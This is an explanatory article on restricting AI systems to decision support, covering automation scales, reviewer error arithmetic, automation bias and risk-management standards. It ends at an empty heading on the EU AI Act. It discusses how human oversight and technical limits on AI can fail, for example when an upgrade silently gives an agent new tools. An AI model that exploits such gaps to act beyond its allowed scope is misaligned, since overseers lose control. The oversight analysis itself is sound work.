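# Restricting an AI system to decision support instead of full automation

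## What does it mean to restrict an AI system to decision support?

An AI system used for decision support gives information, a score or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Under full automation, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case. When organisations find a system too unreliable to act alone, or its mistakes too serious, they often keep it but restrict it to decision support. This changes how the output is used, but the model itself can stay the same.

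A benefits office with 10,000 applications to process might buy a system that reads each application and its attached documents and assesses whether the applicant qualifies. The office could let the system approve and refuse applications alone, so that a refusal letter goes out before any official has opened the file. Or it could use the system only for advice. An official would then look at the system's output, read as much of the file as seems necessary, and decide.

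That official is the reviewer. An override is any decision by the reviewer, right or wrong, that departs from the system's output, such as approving an application the system recommended refusing.

Suppose the office tests the system and finds that it sometimes refuses people who qualify. A risk treatment is a measure the office chooses to change this risk after assessing it. The office could drop the system to avoid the risk altogether. It could also improve the model to make wrong refusals rarer, or speed up appeals so that each wrong refusal does less damage. Restricting the system to decision support is another treatment. It is a type of scope restriction, which limits what a system may be used for or what it may do by itself. A rule that the system may handle housing benefit but not disability benefit would also be a scope restriction, but it would not involve a reviewer.

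Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. Suppose the system's output is wrong in 500 of the 10,000 cases, an error rate (*p*) of 5%. Officials notice and correct 300 of those 500, a detection rate (*d*) of 60%. They also change 95 of the 9,500 correct outputs to wrong decisions, a wrong-override rate (*f*) of 1%. The part of the residual risk that the office can count is the 200 errors officials missed plus the 95 they added.

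### Degrees of automation

Engineers have long treated automation as a matter of degree rather than a choice between advising and deciding. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which deals with remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale that researchers still cite. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A system can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

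The benefits system could do any of the following:

| Stage | What the system does | What it leaves to the official |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finds the applicant's payslips, tenancy agreement and earlier claims | Reading them and judging the claim |
| Analysing it | Flags a missing payslip, or an income figure that conflicts with tax records | Working out whether the gap matters |
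| Analysing it | Scores the applicant 35 out of 100 for likely eligibility | Deciding what a 35 means for this person |
| Choosing | Recommends refusal | Agreeing or overriding |
| Acting | Sends the refusal without waiting for an official | Nothing, unless somebody appeals |

The boundaries are less clear than they look in the table. A score is analysis, but it becomes a recommendation once the office tells its staff to refuse anyone who scores below 40.

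The 2000 paper has a version of the ten-level scale for the choosing stage, and Gawron (2019) reprints it in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers a complete set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. From level 7 up the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether the person hears about it.

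For the benefits office, the line between decision support and full automation falls between levels 5 and 6. If the official is on holiday, an application waits at level 5, but at level 6 the system sends the refusal when the time for a veto expires, without anyone having decided the case. Level 6 is therefore full automation, even though an official could have stopped the refusal.

Gawron also describes a narrower definition from Endsley and Kiris's five-level scale of 1995, in which "decision support" means that the system suggests while the human both decides and acts. If the human only concurs and the system carries out the decision, they call this "consensual" AI and put it one level higher. An official who clicks "confirm" and leaves the software to send the letter would therefore fall outside their definition of decision support, but inside the broader one at the start of this section,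 which depends only on who decides.

Newer scales cover AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. If an agent works through the benefits files by itself and stops only to get a signature on each refusal, its user is an approver, and the agent has the second-highest of the five levels of autonomy. On the 2000 scale, a signature before each refusal is level 5 of ten. "A person approves every refusal" can therefore describe fairly tight or fairly loose control, depending on the scale used and how much the agent did before it asked.

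Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. The benefits office can therefore restrict its system without choosing a less capable one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, uses the same five levels and pairs higher autonomy with stricter controls.

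All these scales describe who does what, but they are less good at predicting how well people will do their part. Gawron reports that Endsley and Kiris found an orderly pattern when automation failed, with people who had been working manually giving the most correct responses and people under full automation the fewest. But Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to fellow human factors researcher Kaber, share Kaber's doubt that such models describe how operators behave in complex systems. They see a "frustrating discrepancy" between what the models predict and what researchers observe. If the benefits office knows that its system operates at level 4, it knows what its officials have to do, but it can't predict from that alone how many wrong refusals they will catch.

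### From a search tool to a recommendation that officials almost always follow

The first four rows of the table all count as decision support but have little else in common. A tool that finds payslips leaves the whole judgement to the official, although the official can't weigh a document that the search missed. A tool that recommends refusal leaves the official to decide only whether to agree. If officials agree nearly every time, we can infer very little from the label "decision support" about where the decision comes from.

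In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, classes decision support systems as partially automated. By the time an official sees a recommendation, the software has already selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them. If the official accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it, a tendency usually called automation bias, the process is in effect automated. Some researchers, following Wagner (2019), call this "quasi-automation".

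The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, which in 2017 deployed a tool that rated people's risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS gives no figures for how often they did so or how many of those decisions were mistakes, so the case is better evidence that the tool influenced officers than that it caused harm.

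A high agreement rate doesn't show whether officials are checking the system's recommendations. If the benefits system is right in 99 cases out of 100, a careful official will agree with it about 99 times out of 100, and so will one who never opens a file. They differ only in the hundredth case, where the system is wrong, so an office that looks only at its agreement rate can't tell them apart.

Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises the organisation to treat the system by default as though it were operating alone, and to set up human oversight to match. The EDPS does not go as far as saying that recommendation systems are automated decision-makers.

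### Approving cases, monitoring, and reviewing overall results

"Human oversight" is a loose term for at least three different jobs, and only one of them amounts to decision support.

In case-by-case approval, commonly called "human in the loop", an official must decide each of the 10,000 applications before its outcome takes effect. In monitoring ("human on the loop"), the system decides the applications while a supervisor watches and can hold back one letter or stop the whole system. In a review of overall results, somebody looks at the decisions in bulk, perhaps once a month, and can order changes to the system or to how the office uses it.

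Monitoring and bulk review are safeguards around full automation, because cases go through without anybody deciding them. An office that has chosen decision support also has good reason to use bulk review, since some faults are invisible in a single file. A refusal over a missing payslip may look sensible, and only the totals would show that most such refusals fall on self-employed people, who don't have payslips.

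*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates oversight into layers. The "real-time" layer covers any intervention on a single output before harm occurs, so it includes both approval and monitoring. In the "systemic" layer, people use aggregate data collected over days or weeks to retrain or redesign the system. The "compliance" layer is for people who enforce legal and contractual duties. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer watches for drift in the model's performance across many patients.

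The popular labels are less dependable. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) recommends a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones. It adds a third category, "human in command", for ultimate authority over the system. Its example of human in command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial. This is very hard to distinguish from its example of a human in the loop, a researcher who checks an AI system's selection of participants for a trial. Anyone who finds these labels in a policy would benefit from asking what the person sees and whether the output can take effect before that person decides.

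Monitoring and bulk review need powers that an official deciding single cases may not have. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) has one set of controls for any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and a second set for systems supervised by operators who can intervene. The second set includes "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. It also includes sampling of decision logs, with 10% as an example rate. At that rate, the benefits office would review 1,000 files and leave 9,000 unread. The EDPS pointed out in its 2025 paper that reviewers see sampled decisions only after they have taken effect. A family may already have gone without money by the time somebody finds the error.

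Some offices will want a mixture, in which the system settles the easy applications and passes the rest to an official. The EDPS describes a welfare system that would hand over cases where income records conflict with the declared income. Only the cases handed over get decision support, and the rest are fully automated. The EDPS warns that even a system that registers high uncertainty may proceed anyway if its designers haven't built in an explicit mechanism for passing the case on.

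### Limits in software and limits on paper

The benefits office can enforce its restriction in two ways. It can deny the system permission to act, so that the system's account can read applications and write a recommendation into the file, but only an official's login can record a decision or release a letter. Or it can leave the system technically able to send refusals, but state in a policy or the supplier's contract that the system's output is advisory.

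Unlike a written limit, a technical limit doesn't depend on staff following it, so it holds even when they are tired, new or behind on their targets. The EDPS favors technical limits, saying that operators' awareness of a system's limitations isn't enough and that systems should have built-in safeguards against operating beyond their intended function. Written limits are still needed because software permissions can't determine who is responsible for a decision or how long an official should spend on a file.

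Singapore's guidance on AI agents, published in January 2026, combines limits on agents with human approval. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, control its access to pre-approved ("whitelisted") services, and require human approval at significant checkpoints. The framework itself, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by the infocomm and media regulator IMDA, treats an agent's limits and permissions as a way to limit risk through design.

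Limits on tools and limits on autonomy are separate controls, though, and Feng and colleagues warn against confusing them. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while one with many tools may still ask its user for feedback before it goes on. Removing the benefits system's access to the letter-sending service limits its tools, but this produces decision support only if an official then decides each case. If a second program picks up every recommendation and sends the matching letter, the office has full automation again, spread over two programs.

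Technical limits are also incomplete, because software can require a login and a click but can't make anybody read the file. An "approve all" button would remove most of the reviewing without changing anyone's permissions. Upgrades can also undo the restriction. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state an agent's maximum autonomy, which a developer would have to renew after a change in the agent's tools or surroundings, such as a new tool that can manipulate a database. If the benefits system got such a tool in a routine update, it might be able to change an applicant's status directly while the office's policy still described it as advisory.

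## Which risks does the restriction lower, and which does it leave or add?

When only an official can refuse an application, the official may catch a wrong output from the benefits system before it reaches the applicant. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists this kind of correction first among nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated decision. Others include slowing the process down, stopping it in an emergency, giving reasons, protecting dignity and taking responsibility. Some of these roles reduce wrong decisions, while others might be worth having even if they didn't.

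### How a human decision can lower risk

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud, with nobody checking for errors. MIDAS sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread and, if no answer came, began taking money from people's wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found an error rate of 93%, compared with 44% of fraud allegations when a human reviewer took part. The difference may not be due to the reviewers, since this wasn't an experiment and the cases they saw may have differed from the rest. Review was also a very poor safeguard, because nearly half of the reviewed allegations were still wrong.

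A reviewer can also correct an output that is reasonable in general but wrong for the person concerned. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical risk tool that assumes doctors can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse a transfusion can adjust the estimate.

Human decisions are slow, which limits the damage from errors. AI can produce errors "at a scale and speed beyond human capacity", according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*. Software acting alone might decide 10,000 applications in a morning, whereas twenty officials deciding 25 each a day would need twenty working days. If someone discovers at the end of the third day that the system misreads a new tax form, the officials will have decided at most 1,500 applications, and the office can hold the rest. The delay helps even if no official notices the error, because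 an applicant's complaint could reveal it.

Officials may also respond differently to the same fault. Suppose the system mishandles every self-employed applicant, and an official has a 5% chance of noticing this in any one file. If those chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that someone will notice within 50 such files, and one report could then protect the applicants still waiting.

But people who share the same training, screens and targets are unlikely to judge cases independently. In Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many approved them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume. If everyone defers to the system, a fault still reaches every case, but more slowly.

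The official can also answer for the decision. A self-employed applicant refused over a missing payslip can explain why there isn't one, and the official can change the result. But officials can only give the real reasons for a decision if they know them. An official who doesn't understand a score of 35 can offer little more than a rationalisation.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want a human to decide even if the human made as many mistakes as the software. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak form of this argument from dignity. In the strong form, a machine that judges people reduces them to their data, while a human decision-maker shows them respect simply by being human.

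Suppose an official confirms 300 refusals a day without opening a file. A human has made each decision, but the applicants have had no more attention than they would have under full automation, and it is hard to see how this respects them. The strong form seems also to require that the official actually consider each case.

In the weak form, the human matters because of what they do, such as listening to the applicant or taking account of unusual circumstances. This is more plausible, but it supports the restriction less firmly, since a good appeal process after an automated decision could do much of this too. The main difference is that the applicant may go without money until the appeal succeeds. The official's judgement may also do little for the applicant's side. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that work on human oversight usually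 centres on the professional using the AI, and is more concerned with whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision. On that view, a phone number and a chance to add documents might do more for dignity than a second official.

Concern for dignity can also be a reason against human review. A wrong refusal that leaves someone unable to pay the rent is degrading too, so an office that accepts more wrong refusals in order to have a human decide replaces one harm to dignity with another.

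The argument from legitimacy has some empirical support. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman, who found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI took part in them, though the source of the data mattered far more to people than who decided. A human presence might also make a decision look more legitimate even when the reasons given are inaccurate, and applicants might then accept refusals that they ought to contest. Legitimacy is a good reason to have a person actually review decisions, but it also gives organizations a motive to pretend that one does.

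### When review corrects more errors than it adds

For accuracy, we can work out when review helps. A share *p* of the system's outputs is wrong. Reviewers miss a share 1 − *d* of those, which leaves *p*(1 − *d*). The remaining 1 − *p* of the outputs are correct, and reviewers change a share *f* of them to wrong decisions, which adds (1 − *p*)*f*. If reviewers correct every error they detect, then:

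final error rate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The system alone would have an error rate of *p*. Review therefore helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, so that *pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*. Rearranged, this becomes:

*p* > *f* / (*d* + *f*)

Suppose the benefits officials are less sharp than in the earlier example and catch only 40% of the system's errors. They still spoil 1% of its correct outputs. The break-even point is then 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2.4%. For 10,000 applications:

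| System's error rate (*p*) | Errors by the system alone | Errors officials miss | Errors officials add | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 90 | 690 |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| 2.4% | 240 | 144 | 98 | 242 |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 99 | 159 |

When the system's error rate is 5%, review prevents 105 errors. If the supplier then lowers the rate to 1%, the same officials working in the same way raise the number of errors from 100 to 159, because they have fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to change wrongly. Managers might never notice, because the office's total has still fallen from 395 to 159. They would have to compare the 159 errors with the 100 the new system would have made alone.

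When the system makes few errors, *f* matters more than *d*. At *p* = 1%, officials who caught 80% of the errors instead of 40% would still leave 119. Even perfect detection would leave 99, one fewer than the system alone. Officials who still caught 40% but spoiled only 0.2% of the correct outputs would leave 80. An office with a good system may therefore prevent more errors by reviewing overrides than by training people to spot more of the system's errors.

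*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) contains a real case of this arithmetic, though with an AI as the reviewer. The system planned workflows by taking a majority vote among candidate plans, and an AI verifier could overrule the vote. The verifier fixed 90 errors and broke 175 correct decisions. When the vote was lopsided, the majority was usually right, so the verifier had many more correct decisions to break than errors to fix. When the researchers let it overrule only close votes, it fixed 38 errors and broke 39 correct decisions on held-out data, so it was almost harmless but still not useful.

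A similar idea for people is to send them only the doubtful cases, where *p* is higher. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) sets two thresholds on the system's score, has people review the cases in between, and chooses the thresholds to get the most correct decisions within a limit on workload. Its equations place false positives only among the cases the system accepts automatically. They in effect assume that reviewers never make one, which makes review look more accurate than it is.

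### Better reviewers and more suspicious ones

An office that finds its officials are missing errors may tell them to be more sceptical. They would then catch more errors, but they would probably also overrule more correct outputs. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates reviewers' sensitivity, which is how well they can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from their response bias, which is how much evidence they need before they report an error.

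*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas. In the notation used here they are:

sensitivity = z(*d*) − z(*f*)

threshold = −½ [z(*d*) + z(*f*)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 1% becomes about −2.3. Officials with *d* = 40% and *f* = 1% have a sensitivity of about 2.1. The table keeps sensitivity at roughly that value and changes only the threshold:

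| How readily officials override | *d* | *f* | Final errors at *p* = 5% | Final errors at *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 15% | 0.1% | 435 | 95 |
| As before | 40% | 1% | 395 | 159 |
| Readily | 80% | 11% | 1,145 | 1,109 |

The suspicious officials catch twice as many errors as before, but they also more than double the total number of errors. They would still rank first on a test that counted only the errors they caught. With the better system, the reluctant officials do best and are the only ones who improve on the system's own results. Officials who override less after an upgrade may therefore be responding sensibly.

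*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. It shows that an ideal reviewer uses two thresholds, and needs less evidence for a conclusion that the system supports. Some deference is therefore rational, and it becomes automation bias only when it exceeds what the system's reliability justifies.

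Recommendations can change how much evidence people require for a decision without their noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who got recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time accepted a theme on less evidence than people without AI, although overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. People who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation required about as much evidence as those without AI. Participants who knew more about the task shifted just as much as the others, but all were lay people solving word puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. In the benefits office, a similar shift could mean more wrong refusals and fewer wrong approvals, with the total number of errors unchanged.

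### What the error model leaves out

The formula counts every error equally, but the system's errors might be mostly wrong refusals, while the officials' are mostly small overpayments that the office can recover. If an error by the system does ten times as much harm as one by an official, the break-even point falls from 2.4% to about 0.25%, and review is worth having even with the better system. If the officials' errors do more harm, the break-even point rises.

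The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but people may check less carefully when errors are rare, and they may be right to. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check an AI's draft, weighing that time against the time they would lose later to a missed error. In one example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed error takes up ten hours. Checking is then not worth the time if the AI's error rate is below about 0.85%. Above that point, a worker who knows the true error rate checks just enough to bring it down to about 0.85%, whatever it was at the start. The worker therefore catches about 83% of errors when *p* is 5%, but only 15% when *p* is 1%. The model favors review in one respect, because it assumes that workers never wrongly override the AI.

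Reviewers who think the system is better than it is will check too little. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers instead of people. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. With people, attention is a further problem. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, describes reviewers who have too much to verify and reviewers who lose vigilance because too little happens, and notes that one person can be both on the same day. Experiments on how often people catch errors give very different values of *d*, so an office can't safely assume that any one of them applies to its own reviewers.

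An average *d* can also mislead when some errors are much harder to see than others. If half of the system's 500 errors are obvious and officials catch 70% of them, while the other half are subtle and officials catch 10%, the average is 40%. Suppose an upgrade then removes all the obvious errors, which leaves 250. A manager who still assumed 40% would expect about 248 errors after review, nearly the same as without it. But officials would miss 225 of the subtle errors and add about 98 of their own, for a total of 323.

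Reviewers and the system often both miss subtle errors because they rely on the same forged payslip or outdated record. Human review is more useful when reviewers can look beyond what the system checked. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI-assisted checks on US food benefit payments, assumes that the AI can't detect some types of error. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target if people reviewed only the flagged cases, and 27 met it if people also did ordinary reviews of other cases.

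Finally, using the formula requires deciding which decisions are wrong. This is fairly easy when the question is whether an applicant's income was below the limit, but Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer looking for unfairness first has to choose a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical hiring system whose supplier sets minimum selection rates for minority groups, and raises the question of whether the employer's reviewer must apply the supplier's standard of fairness. If the reviewer may apply a different standard, the same override can be a correction under one and an error under the other.

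### Risks that remain

Human review doesn't remove bias from the system's scores, and reviewers may follow biased advice even when they know about the bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others got advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans, and were warned that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, and the biased advice made them less likely to choose women and Italians.

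However, even when the AI clearly favored one applicant, the reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their review let through some of the AI's bias and added some of their own. Warnings may still be worth giving. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that they made people less likely to take on an AI's bias.

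Reviewers won't catch bad data if they check the system's recommendation against the same data. If the tax record still shows last year's income, the official who compares the recommendation with that record will find that they agree.

Wrong advice can also be persuasive. According to the EDPS, IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many doctors didn't have the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. Explanations don't necessarily help. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS cites, the clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when they received wrong recommendations with simple explanations.

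### Delay, cost, inconsistency and blame

The restriction delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones, so thousands of people who qualify wait longer for their money. If an official spends ten minutes on each file, 10,000 applications take about 1,670 hours. With the weaker system, review prevents 105 errors, or one for roughly every 16 hours of work. With the better system, review takes the same 1,670 hours, and the office makes 59 more errors than it would without review.

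Review also makes decisions less consistent. Software normally gives the same answer to two applicants with identical files, but two officials may accept one and refuse the other, who would have good reason to feel cheated. Over time, officials who mostly confirm recommendations may also lose some of the skill they need to question them.

Human review can also become an excuse for using a bad system. The EDPS warns that organisations may put less effort into testing if they expect people to catch the errors. An office that bought a system with *p* = 10% on the grounds that an official checks everything would have 690 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if it had insisted on a system with *p* = 1% and used it without review.

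The official may also take the blame for errors they had little chance of preventing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators judged the level from a tank that remained full, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this account left out the control room's designers and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged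 pipe.

Some people in this position are at fault. Elish also discusses the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show. They also found that Uber's system did too little to keep the driver attentive, so the company was at fault too.

Elish's examples come from control rooms, cockpits and cars, but something similar could happen in an office. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the decision. A benefits official who has three minutes per file and can't see what a score is based on lacks enough time and information. Putting that official's name on the refusal letter mostly protects the people who chose the system and set the targets.

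## When do risk management standards accept the restriction as a treatment?

Suppose the benefits office writes in its risk register: "Risk: wrong refusals. Treatment: an official decides every case." The main risk management standards mostly set out how an organisation should choose a safeguard, check that it works and decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk. They rarely endorse a particular safeguard for a particular system, so they don't determine whether this entry is good enough, and the same restriction can be acceptable in one office but not another.

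### Avoiding a risk or making it less likely

ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, is a general guide for organisations of any kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), or ISO/IEC 23894, follows the same clauses and adds advice specific to AI. The options for treating a risk have changed little since the 2009 edition of ISO 31000, from which BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment* reprints them. The benefits office could use any of them:

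| Option | What the benefits office could do |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Stop using the system for applications it might refuse |
| Take or increase a risk to pursue an opportunity | Extend the system to more benefits to shorten the queue |
| Remove the source | Take out the component that misreads payslips |
| Change the likelihood | Have an official check each recommendation |
| Change the consequences | Keep paying applicants while they appeal |
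| Share the risk | Make the supplier cover some losses, or buy insurance |
| Retain the risk | Knowingly accept the errors that remain |

Restriction to decision support counts as a different type of treatment for different risks. The office might fear that a software fault will send out 4,000 refusal letters overnight. If the system's account can't record decisions or release letters, the office has avoided this risk, though one could also call this removing the source. The safeguard works without anyone having to notice the fault.

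Another risk is that the office refuses people who qualify. The system can still contribute to this harm, because an official may follow its wrong recommendation. For this risk, the restriction changes only the likelihood, by an amount that depends on the official. If officials catch 60% of the system's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct outputs, as in the first example of the benefits office, the number of wrong decisions falls from 500 to 295.

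The two claims need different evidence. The office has to show that the block works for the overnight letters, but for the wrong refusals it has to know how good its officials are at catching them. The second is harder to establish, and an office that enters "avoided" for both hasn't done so.

Restricting the system to decision support can also change the consequences of a fault, because the fault reaches fewer applicants when officials work slowly. It doesn't share the risk in ISO's sense, which requires involving another party, for example through a contract. An official's signature may shift the blame for a wrong decision, but it doesn't reduce the amount of money the applicant loses.

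A case in Singapore's framework for AI agents shows an organisation using several options at once. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. The company first scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the tickets as follows:

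- For about 10% of tickets, including security changes, the agent does nothing. In ISO's terms, Dayos avoids the risk.
- For about 30%, such as failed connections between programs, the agent investigates and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. This is decision support, and it lowers the likelihood of a bad fix.
- For about 60%, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer. Dayos retains more of the risk here, because it can reverse any mistake, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.

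IMDA reports how much money Dayos saved on licences but not how many bad fixes the engineers catch. The case is therefore a good model for deciding where to use decision support, but it is not evidence of how well decision support works there.

### What the office must document, and who accepts the rest

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, covers the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI. Unlike ISO 31000, which offers guidance, it contains requirements that an organisation must meet to conform.

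In rough outline, the benefits office would first set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It would then assess how likely a wrong refusal is and how it would affect applicants and society, as well as the office itself. Finally, it would choose a treatment, such as decision support, and work out every control the treatment needs. These might include a login that can't release letters, training for officials, a minimum time per file and a check on sampled decisions.

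Next, the office compares its controls with the reference list in the standard's Annex A to check that it hasn't left out a necessary one. It may exclude listed controls or add its own, but it must justify what it includes and excludes in a statement of applicability. Finally, it writes a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

The comparison is useful because "an official decides" involves several controls, though it looks like one. An office that restricts the login but does not give officials access to the payslips has carried out only part of its treatment.

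Formal acceptance also means that someone must decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. In the example, a manager would have to accept 295 wrong decisions in every 10,000. But the office itself sets the criteria the manager uses to judge that number, so conformity is better evidence of an orderly process than of a low error rate. A lax office could follow every step and still refuse many people who qualify.

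The office also cannot assume that a control works because it appears in the plan. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". The definition comes from ISO 31000, so the caution is not specific to AI. The office must plan how to evaluate whether its actions are effective. If nobody has measured how many errors the officials catch, a manager who accepts "the residual risk" does not know how large that risk is.

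ISO/IEC 23894 advises organisations to identify people with authority to address AI risks. It suggests asking people affected by automated decisions, who in this case would include benefit applicants, where human oversight is needed. It also warns that staff may lose expertise as AI increasingly supports their decisions, so restricting the system to decision support might slowly weaken the human review that the restriction relies on.

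When AI replaces an existing system, ISO/IEC 23894 suggests comparing the risks of the two. The comparison can change whether a residual risk is judged acceptable. If officials working without AI used to make 400 wrong decisions in 10,000, then 295 is an improvement, but if they used to make 200, the AI system has made things worse even though it is restricted to advice.

### Why makers of medical devices try safer design first

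The general standards let an organisation choose freely among the treatments. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, is stricter. It applies to manufacturers, including those that make software, and covers a device's whole life.

Trevino's guide to the standard lists three ways to control risk, in order of preference. The manufacturer should first try to make the device inherently safe, so that a hazardous situation can't occur. If this isn't feasible, the manufacturer adds protective measures. Warnings, instructions and user training come last, for risks that protective measures don't reduce enough. A saw that can't start with its guard open is safer than one with a warning sticker, because the sticker works only if people read and obey it.

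Decision support falls at several places in this order. Denying the system permission to send letters is a design measure. A screen that makes the official open the payslip before deciding is a protective measure. How well the official then reads the payslip depends mostly on training, instructions and time, so that part of the treatment resembles the last and least preferred option. This ranking is an inference, because ISO 14971 is a standard for medical devices, not benefits offices.

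Workplace safety guidance supports the same conclusion. *Three Steps to Treating Your Organizational Risks*, from ASSP, a US society of safety professionals, advises organisations to always link their choice of treatment to the hierarchy of controls. That hierarchy usually ranks eliminating a hazard first, followed by substituting something safer, engineering controls, administrative controls such as procedures and training, and finally protective equipment. Human review would count as an administrative control.

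An order of preference still allows the less preferred measures. A model that makes no errors may not exist, and an official may know something about an applicant that no designer could have built into the system. But under the order, the benefits office should consider whether it could get a better system before it relies on its officials.

ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that the control they choose is in place and that it works. For the benefits office, testing the login would show that the limit is in place, but the office would have to test the officials to show that their review catches errors. Manufacturers then evaluate the residual risk. If it is too high and they can't practicably reduce it further, they may weigh it against the device's benefits.

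The next step is to check for risks that the control itself creates. In the benefits office, these include the 95 correct outputs that officials change to wrong ones and the delays that leave families without money. The office skips this check if it counts only the errors its officials catch.

The manufacturer also has to judge the overall residual risk, using criteria that may differ from those for each individual risk. The benefits office might find its wrong refusals, delays and inconsistent decisions each just tolerable, but still conclude that together they are too much to impose on applicants.

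Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets objective criteria for acceptable risk, and the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels. It also doesn't cover decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. A company that relies on doctors to catch its diagnostic software's errors is therefore relying on people whose work the standard doesn't govern.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

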